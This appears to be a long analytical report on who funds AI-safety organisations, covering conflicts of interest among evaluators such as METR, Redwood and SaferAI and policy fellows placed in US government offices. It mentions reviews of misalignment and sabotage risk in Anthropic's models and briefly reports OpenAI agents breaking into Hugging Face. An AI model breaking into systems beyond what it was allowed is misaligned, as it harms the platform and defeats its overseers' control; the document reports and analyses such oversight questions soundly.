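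An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that scientific and technological progress had greatly improved people's lives and that much of the organisation's work focused on such progress. The spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The organisation described the work it funds as thoughtful and nonpartisan. In the quoted reply, Open Philanthropy disputed the motive Sacks had ascribed to it but didn't address the sums.

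Sacks argues that a few donors funded these organisations, that the organisations tried to frighten the public, and that this made the public distrustful. The records support the first claim well and the second somewhat, but they can't establish the third.

The poll is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's grants caused distrust, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. The percentages match those in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which also gives 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. The Dutch received far less of this money but were slightly more distrustful than Americans, which would be odd if American grants were the main cause of distrust. A better test would compare attitudes before and after a campaign, in places that had it and places that didn't.

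Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. That is a good objection to the idea that donors planted the public's fears, though a campaign about extinction could make people warier of AI in general. Adelstein also argued that people shouldn't think a risk is imaginary just because the wealthy believe in it.

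The records show some spending aimed at a mass audience. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two popular YouTube channels for animated videos. Together, these amounts are about 1.5 percent of the $780 million she attributed to the funder at the time. Other grantees also talk to the public, so the true share is higher, but The Philadelphia Inquirer describes social media videos as a change of strategy for a movement that had long concentrated on elite institutions.

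The newspaper's figures for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suggest that paying other channels can bring a much larger audience. The videos on the group's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode the group sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Finding out whether viewers changed their minds would take a survey or an experiment.

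Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement is "top down", not grassroots. She has also described an exception, the protest group Stop AI, which had a few full-time members, some volunteers and no funding from the large donors. A map of grants would leave such a group out, even though its members share many of the fears that the funded organisations work on. They must have come to those fears some other way than through a grant to the group, perhaps by reading or listening to the same people.

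The best evidence of coordination in Weiss-Blatt's work is a single grant. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reports that FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. The grant is only about 0.1% of the amount listed for the FLI network in the October total, but it is evidence of a funder paying for groups to align what they say, which even billions of dollars in ordinary research grants would not be. Weiss-Blatt's description doesn't include which other groups took part or whether they changed their message. An analyst could look for that in the center's reports to FLI, or compare the groups' public statements from before and after the grant.

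## METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI: evaluators with funding ties to the companies they judge

Evaluators need more independence than most grantees because the public relies on them to judge whether a company's models are safe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and suggested METR as an example. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Bass objected that METR could not judge Anthropic because it depended financially on Anthropic's success.

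According to Bass, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and they now make up most of its portfolio. The shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Good Ventures is the main funder of the organisations around METR. Many of METR's backers would fail if Anthropic did, and would have more to spend on evaluators if it prospered. Bass concludes that METR "cannot afford to disrupt that growth".

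Funding ties could soften METR's evaluations even if its staff were entirely sincere and nobody ever gave them instructions. It would be enough for people who know where their field's money comes from to choose slightly gentler words, or to hire colleagues who would. This would leave few records, but an analyst can still check the financial links.

### From Anthropic's shares to METR's budget

| Link in Bass's chain | Evidence |
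| --- | --- |
| Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares | Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit, but their spokesman declined to name it |
| The shares are most of its portfolio | Bass's own analysis |
| Good Ventures pays for METR | METR doesn't list it as a donor; some of its money seems to have reached METR indirectly |
| METR would lose its funding if Anthropic failed | Unclear, because METR's list of donors gives no amounts |
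| METR softens its findings to protect the shares | None |

The first two links may soon be easy to check. American private foundations must list their investments in their tax returns, and the deadline for 2025 returns, with the usual extension, was November 2026.

The third financial link is the weakest. METR's listed funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the British government's AI Security Institute and many others, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes parallel work by the research institute RAND on the misuse of AI, while METR used its share of the funding to test whether models can act autonomously.

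*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. The programme's terms would help test this suspicion. If RAND held an open competition with several serious applicants, routing the money through RAND would look much less like a way to hide the donor.

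METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Paul Christiano, who founded and led the center, became a trustee of Anthropic in 2023, when METR was still part of the center. For a few months, he therefore helped oversee a company that his own evaluators worked with. That tie was closer than any in Bass's chain, but it ended years ago.

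Bass also overlooked other METR donors with links to Anthropic's investors. METR receives money on the recommendation of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of that round also names Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences as an investor. Jane Street later bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, although the gift to METR came from Jane Street employees, not the firm. These donors would be a better starting point than Good Ventures for a critic trying to show that METR takes money from Anthropic's shareholders.

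How much any of this matters depends on the size of each link. If a funder cuts its grants in proportion to its assets, an evaluator's loss from a fall in Anthropic's share price is roughly

loss of income = a × b × c,

where a is the fall in the share price, b is the share of the funder's assets in Anthropic stock, and c is the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the funder. Suppose that 60 percent of the assets are in Anthropic stock. If Anthropic collapsed completely, an evaluator with 90 percent of its income from the funder would lose 54 percent of its budget, while one with 10 percent would lose 6 percent.

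Both would lose much less from a single critical report. Even if it lowered Anthropic's share price by 5 percent, a very large effect, they would lose 2.7 and 0.3 percent. Bass may be right that some evaluators would need large cuts to survive Anthropic's failure, but this gives them little reason to soften any one report. They would have more to fear from a funder that disliked the report and stopped paying, or a company that ended their access.

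### Rules on company money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. *Why donate?* says METR also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Its earlier rule seems to have been looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR founder Beth Barnes mentioned a limit that excluded senior decision-makers and kept some donations below half of METR's funding.

The current rule will become more important as Anthropic's employees start to give away their new wealth. It bars their direct gifts but is harder to apply to pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which also support METR. An employee who gives to a pooled fund without choosing the grantees has arguably not directed a donation to METR, though some of the money could still reach it.

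METR accepts large amounts of free tokens from AI companies, which sell the use of their models by the token. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. Tokens are less valuable to METR than cash because it can't pay salaries with them, but if the companies stopped providing them, it would have to raise more money or do less research.

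Not every evaluator favors refusing payment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators "should be fairly compensated", as they are in older industries, where companies pay their own financial auditors, for instance. An evaluator with many paying clients could survive losing one, whereas an evaluator that relies on grants may have only one or two funders who understand its work. But a paying client can also switch to a more lenient evaluator.

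Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule doesn't mention shares owned by an evaluator's donors, so METR could meet it even if everything in Bass's chain were true.

Both rules mainly cover money, but METR's closest ties to Anthropic are personal. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Several prominent employees came from Coefficient Giving, whose former head, Karnofsky, is now at Anthropic. He helped write *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own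 in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside it.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be useful, because outsiders can't tell whether the METR employees with friends at Anthropic are the ones who review Anthropic. Gyges also compares METR to an auditor who lived in the same house as the client and whose executive married the client's sister, but the shared house and the marriage involved Karnofsky, who has never run METR.

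### Redwood's grant and SaferAI's investor

The dependence argument fits Redwood Research better, because of its $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in two groups, Redwood and METR, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget rises and falls with the companies' share prices.

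Redwood's accounts suggest that it can operate for some time without new grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned post on the blog Inside the Black Box, cites tax filings that show about $10 million in revenue in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working, while its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. American accounting rules generally count a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, so the drop in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that a donor stopped giving. At the 2024 spending level, a $36 million grant would last about twelve years. Redwood's costs have probably risen since then, but once a funder has paid a grant of that size, the grantee can risk annoying it for a while, until the renewal date approaches.

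In the OpenAI investigation, Redwood's funding also creates the opposite conflict to the one Bass describes. If the funder's wealth depends on Anthropic, the funder would benefit from harsh findings about Anthropic's main competitor. Redwood's criticism of OpenAI is therefore no evidence that Redwood would be equally hard on Anthropic.

SaferAI rates twelve companies on how they manage risk, using 65 criteria. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the rating method, and that it publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. If so, SaferAI is more directly tied to an Anthropic investor than METR is, and has a weaker public rule for handling that tie. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the chapter that warned about conflicts of interest among the movement's funders.

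The post is not very reliable. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later gives the same figure for its spending on all causes since 2011, for which it is far too low. It also reports that SaferAI downgraded Anthropic three times, but the three scores it lists (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two downgrades. The last score seems to come from a new percentage scale. Time reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had given Anthropic 35 percent, or 1.75 out of 5, and OpenAI 33 percent. Some of the decline could therefore come from the new method.

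Anthropic still came first each time. A low score does a company little harm if all its competitors score lower, so an investor in Anthropic would probably care more about the ranking than the score. The Future of Life Institute's safety index has also put Anthropic first, but Tallinn co-founded that institute, so the two rankings are not independent.

### What the evaluators have published

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's safety case. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Three more assessments followed in the autumn.

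*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models would pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the same subject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. Journalists covered this assessment in particular, for example in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

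| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 October | Misalignment | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November | Automated research | Catastrophic risk low, but the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold | Could redact non-public information |
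| 5 November | Speed of development | About twice as fast as a year earlier | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

These reports show an evaluator willing to embarrass Anthropic. The finding on speed was especially awkward because it came two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Still, both reviews in the table accept the company's main claim, that the risk was low, while criticising the argument for it. In October, METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. That position is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic, which could keep its models in use while it improved its report.

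The Center for AI Safety went further with its statement of 18 November 2026 that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Besides the charge about self-improving AI, the organisers criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Anthropic sold its shares to the public the next day, so the timing suggests that the center was not trying to protect a funder's stake in the company.

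The center's past funding from Open Philanthropy makes this a good test of Bass's argument, though reports differ on how large a share it was. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 review put it at over 90 percent of the center's funds, while *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at nearly half of operating revenue in 2022 and 2023. Neither figure covers the years after 2023, and if the center had found other donors by November 2026, the statement would be weaker evidence that dependent grantees speak freely.

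METR needs access to the companies it evaluates, while the center can campaign against Anthropic without it, and this difference may matter more than money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the exercise's design and some of its smaller judgment calls. It had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. These were concessions made for access, and none of these sources has a comparable example of an evaluator softening a finding to protect a donor's shares.

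### Why criticism doesn't prove independence

A record of critical reports is hard to interpret without knowing how often an independent evaluator would have been critical. If an evaluator with no ties would criticise 80 percent of a company's safety reports and a compromised one would criticise 50 percent, the chance of exactly three critical reviews out of four would be 41 percent for the independent evaluator and 25 percent for the compromised one. That result would favour independence by only 1.6 to 1. METR's few reviews of Anthropic can't rule out a moderate bias, although they count against the idea that METR simply writes what Anthropic wants.

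Medical researchers have enough studies to measure such a bias. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. The gap was larger for conclusions than for results, so some of the bias was probably in how researchers described their findings. That would be relevant to METR, whose reviews consist mostly of judgments about how convincing an argument is. But companies may have sponsored better drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

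A 2006 study by Stephan Heres and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reviewing trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90 percent of the trials with a company sponsor, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The same drug could do better in a trial its maker paid for and worse in one a competitor paid for, so the results can't all be right.

These studies cover companies that paid for research on their own products, a closer tie than a donation from someone who owns shares in the company. But weaker ties may also matter. Rosa Ahn and colleagues looked at the personal finances of lead researchers in 195 drug trials published in 2013. A lead researcher had financial ties to the drug's maker in 76 percent of the trials with positive results and 49 percent of those with negative results. The association remained after they accounted for who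 had funded the trial. This doesn't prove the money changed anyone's mind, because companies may prefer to hire researchers who already believe in their drugs.

Evaluators can also show bias in what they choose to study. A donor who never interferes with a report can still fund tests of dangerous abilities but not research into topics such as how a company lobbies. The evaluator's published verdicts could then all be harsh and accurate even though it never studies the questions that worry the company most. Checking for this bias would require a list of the projects that evaluators proposed and their funders or the companies turned down.

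Unpublished reports are another gap. In its spring 2026 exercise, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", so a company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Such omissions can greatly distort the record, as they have in medicine. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator to the results that later appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. Someone reading only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator's figure was 51 percent.

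METR's newer terms make such gaps easier to see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that, in the October arrangement, Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact information, but in its November assessments METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

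Readers of the assessment of development speed therefore know that they can't check most of the important evidence. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but the same rule could also hide evidence that embarrasses the company.

These terms also don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Gyges, who wrote a month before Anthropic announced them, argued that the company can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to supervise a company with thousands. Amodei's proposal had cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor over a bad report.

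### Matched verdicts

The best way to find out whether funding or access affects evaluators would be to have others without those ties judge the same thing. Ratings of AI companies don't yet allow this comparison. Stanford University's 2023 transparency index ranked Anthropic sixth out of ten companies, with 36 points out of 100, whereas SaferAI has always ranked it first. Both could be right, because Stanford measured how much the companies disclosed about their models, while SaferAI measures how they manage risk.

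A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how a fair comparison could work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Under this system, other inspectors also repeated some of the measurements, and auditors could later earn more for accuracy.

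Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the central fund and how much to the repeated measurements. It does suggest that who selects and pays an auditor can make a large difference, at least where the auditor measures something definite and the client could lose its licence.

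AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random. A second team, chosen because it has different donors and no friends at the company, would then review some of the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. Both teams would need the same access and redaction rules, or differences between their verdicts might simply reflect what each could see. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

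A second team with no ties would be hard to find. Of the other organisations Anthropic named in October, Accenture runs a joint business group with it, and Hugging Face's investors include Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The AI Security Institute holds no shares in the companies, but it relies on their cooperation for some of its tests and also donates to METR. An alternative is to use evaluators with opposing ties, as in the trials of antipsychotics. If evaluators with Anthropic investors among their donors favoured Anthropic, and evaluators with links to OpenAI or Google favoured those companies, the pattern would be informative even though none of the evaluators was neutral.

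An analyst comparing separate sets of reports would need about 200 verdicts each from tied and untied evaluators to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Lundh found for favourable results, assuming half of all untied verdicts were favourable. Paired reviews of the same reports should need fewer, because differences between the reports would cancel out, as differences between borrowers did in the Italian banking study. A dozen pairs would probably reveal only a large bias.

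## Policy fellowships and think tanks that place staff in government

Governments can also check AI companies and, unlike METR, can force them to cooperate, but they need staff who understand the technology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, recruits people who know AI or biotechnology, trains them, and pays their salaries while they work in government offices and think tanks in Washington. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico investigated Horizon's funding. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises his finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows.

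Several fellows had influential hosts. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help write AI legislation, and all three had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

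Politico described the fellows as "closely tied to a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. Blumenthal's plan fits this criticism poorly because a licensing system would restrain the companies directly, though it might also keep out smaller competitors.

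### Horizon's donors and its reply

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The article treats Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as two supporters, although both mainly gave away the same couple's money. Horizon also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, and had support from smaller family foundations.

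Responding to the criticism, Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He said it would turn down donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson stressed to Politico that the two organisations were separate. Horizon has since told the Washington Examiner that both its fellows and its donors "span the ideological spectrum".

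The donor policy leaves funders considerable room for influence. A funder that thinks AI could be catastrophic doesn't need to ask for a particular bill if it expects officials who understand AI to worry more about it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His description fits the former OpenAI employee better than it fits Horizon's main donors, who owned shares in the AI company Anthropic but were not one themselves.

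### Fellows as brokers

The sociologist Ronald Burt gave the standard account of why such a position might matter. In *Structural Holes* (1992), he argued that people gain an advantage by connecting groups that otherwise have little contact. Someone who spans the gap between two such groups, which Burt called a structural hole, hears things earlier than colleagues do and can choose what to pass on. Burt later tested the idea by asking 673 managers at an American electronics company how to improve its supply chain. Senior executives tended to give higher ratings to ideas from managers with contacts in several groups.

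Burt's measure of the opposite condition, being stuck inside one group, is called constraint:

constraint of i = sum, over i's contacts j, of (p(i,j) + sum, over other contacts q, of p(i,q) × p(q,j))².

Here p(i,j) is the share of i's relationships, weighted by strength, that goes to j. A contact adds more constraint if i's other contacts also deal with that person.

Suppose a legislative aide has four contacts, all in the same office, who all know one another. If all ties are equally strong, the aide's constraint is 0.77. A fellow also has four contacts, but two are in the office and two are at a think tank, and each pair know each other but not the other pair. The fellow's constraint is 0.56, and it would be 0.25 if none of the four knew each other. If the fellow introduces everyone, the score rises to 0.77 and the advantage disappears, although the office is now better informed. A fellow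 who introduces the office to experts would therefore score worse over time than one who keeps those contacts separate.

Horizon fellows have unusually wide contacts for junior staff. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for applicants, mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. But Burt's measure gives the same score to a fellow who calls five experts with five different opinions and one who calls five experts who agree, as long as the experts in each group don't know one another.

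In 1989 Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez classified brokers by the group they belong to. A gatekeeper belongs to the group that receives information and decides what to let in, whereas a representative belongs to the group that sends it. Horizon says its fellows are fully supervised by their hosts, which would make them gatekeepers, while critics see them as representatives. Because the ties are identical in both cases, an analyst has to decide whether to group fellows with the organization that supervises them or the one that pays them. A similar choice arises with the OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

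### Selection, pay and the House rules

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 class answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and take a short paid test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, then approach possible hosts with Horizon's help. Most receive several offers. Fellows can apply to work in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank, except junior fellows, who can only work at think tanks. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, but the applicant pool could still be skewed because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to apply.

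The Horizon fellowship has grown quickly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in the 2026 class, the largest so far. Horizon also ran a part-time career programme for over 60 people and committed about $400,000 in grants to them. Basic salaries have risen too, with the 2026 figures taken from *Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the grants website Grantable.

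| Level | 2023 | 2026 class | 2027 class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | | | $190,000 or more |

Horizon has also started a faster scheme that sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). It pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and its senior fellows start at $250,000, which is more than the $174,000 a member of Congress earns. In 2023 Zwetsloot thought Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Horizon may need to pay this much to compete with AI companies, but such high pay makes it harder for an agency to keep the person once the nonprofit stops paying.

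Most Horizon fellows stay in the field. Binghamton University reports that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, puts the share at 100 percent for those who had finished when it was written. Supporters cite such figures as success, and critics cite them as evidence of lasting influence. Neither figure shows what the fellowship changed, because applicants already want policy careers. Comparing fellows with finalists whom Horizon rejected would be more useful.

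The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) permits nonprofits to pay people who work in House offices under an exception for educational programmes. Press accounts usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 instead. House offices generally can't accept free labour, but they may take a fellow if the programme mainly benefits the fellow rather than the office and gives no undue advantage to special interests. Horizon fits this exception awkwardly, because its main argument is that offices badly need its fellows' expertise.

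The manual also forbids duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. In its example, a scientist whom a drug company still pays may work for the Science Committee but not on bills that would directly help the company. The rule is easy to apply to a drug company. It is much harder to say what would benefit Horizon, which sells nothing, and the wording does not clearly reach a sponsor's donors. Fellows have to follow the same conduct rules as employees, but the committee admits that, technically, the House can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ. (The Senate, where the fellows in Politico's main examples worked, has its own rules.)

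### RAND, Georgetown and the AI Safety Institute

Think tanks offer another route into government, through their research and through staff who are seconded to government or leave to join it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot helped launch CSET and found there that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, which gave him the idea for Horizon. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, which has hosted Horizon fellows. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has run CSET since 2025, and its annual report for that year describes a strategic review under new leadership.

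RAND is the best-documented case of influence. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of safety tests. Shortly before, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that the White House was about to announce. Politico reported in December that RAND had recommended reporting requirements like those in the order, and RAND confirmed that some of its staff had helped draft it. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity work.

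Matheny had some reason to impress his own staff, but RAND's confirmation makes his claim more credible. That still doesn't show that the money led to the provision. Governments have asked RAND for advice since the 1940s, and Matheny had recently worked in the White House, so officials would probably have consulted him without the funding.

Matheny's tie to Anthropic deserves at least as much attention. He was a trustee of the company when RAND advised on an order that would apply to it. He stepped down in December, and Anthropic said he wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The order put a burden on Anthropic, so it is unclear whether the conflict worked for or against the company, but it would have been better if he had resigned before the drafting.

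The same month, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They asked how NIST would choose which outside groups to fund for research, and complained that much AI safety research was self-referential and had too little outside review. Press reports identified RAND as a likely recipient. The complaint was partly about network structure, since researchers in a small field who review one another's work can easily take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

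In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, who had left Anthropic's trust that month, as the institute's head of AI safety. VentureBeat had reported in March, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff objected to him because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, having helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, so his appointment can be explained without his ties to funders. In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

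### What the fellows and funded papers changed

To show influence, an analyst has to connect a person or paper to a decision, and then ask whether the decision would have been different without them. Few of the cases reach the second step.

| Measure | Link to a fellow or think tank | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order | RAND staff helped with the drafting | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
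| Chip export controls, October 2023 | Matheny said RAND's analysis had informed them | Still partly in force in December 2025, when Trump allowed sales of a chip they had blocked |
| Blumenthal's licensing plan, 2023 | A fellow in his office | Congress did not pass it |
| Schumer group's AI roadmap, 2024 | Fellows with the other three senators | Not binding |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | A fellow in the sponsor's office | Congress left it out of the final defence bill |
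| Pre-release testing, 2024 | Christiano at the AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name |

AEI's *2025 Tech Year in Review* (2025) notes that Trump withdrew the "more cautious" Biden order early in the year. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold as the order, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators could have copied that number from the order without reading a RAND paper, so RAND's influence may have carried over into the state law without any tie that an analyst could map.

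The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The newspaper also found two Horizon profiles of fellows who had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The profiles are evidence of what the fellows worked on, but anyone in the bureau job might have done the same work, because the bureau administers export controls.

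Schumer's three allies are unlikely to have all received fellows by chance. If ten of the hundred senators had a fellow and were chosen at random, the probability that all three allies were among them would be less than one in a thousand. But senators in charge of AI legislation have the most use for an AI expert, and ambitious fellows would prefer their offices. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon placed anyone. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023) named Young's legislative director and a legislative assistant, not a fellow, as the people leading his work on AI.

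Their roadmap of May 2024 also looks little like the work of a captured group. Its most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year in federal money on AI research and innovation, and it proposed few binding rules. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) concluded that Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. Fellows could have influenced Congress by helping to stop bills, as critics feared in 2023, but Congress passes few bills on most contested subjects, whether or not fellows work there.

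Nobody appears to have published a comparison of offices that had AI fellows with similar offices that did not. The closest evidence is a 2017 study of ordinary staff, in which Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan reported that House members whose offices had exchanged senior aides voted more alike, and were more alike in how effectively they passed bills, than would otherwise be expected. Aides may move between offices that would have behaved similarly anyway, so the study has the same homophily problem as the studies of corporate boards.

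Horizon could probably provide a better test from its own records. Most fellows get several offers, so some offices wanted a fellow who chose another host. Those offices make a fairer comparison than offices that never asked for one. But the sample would be small, since the Washington Examiner counted only nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices with Horizon fellows. With 15 offices in each group, an analyst would be likely to detect only a very large effect, such as a fellow raising an office's chance of sponsoring an AI bill from 20 to 70 percent. The count also shows that Horizon fellows worked for both parties.

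### Older fellowships and company money

Congress had outside fellows long before AI became a political issue. The American Political Science Association has sent them since 1953 and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) since 1973. TechCongress, which began placing technologists in members' offices in 2016, is closer to Horizon in its aims. The older programmes generally cover many subjects, so no donor can use them to add staff who work on just one.

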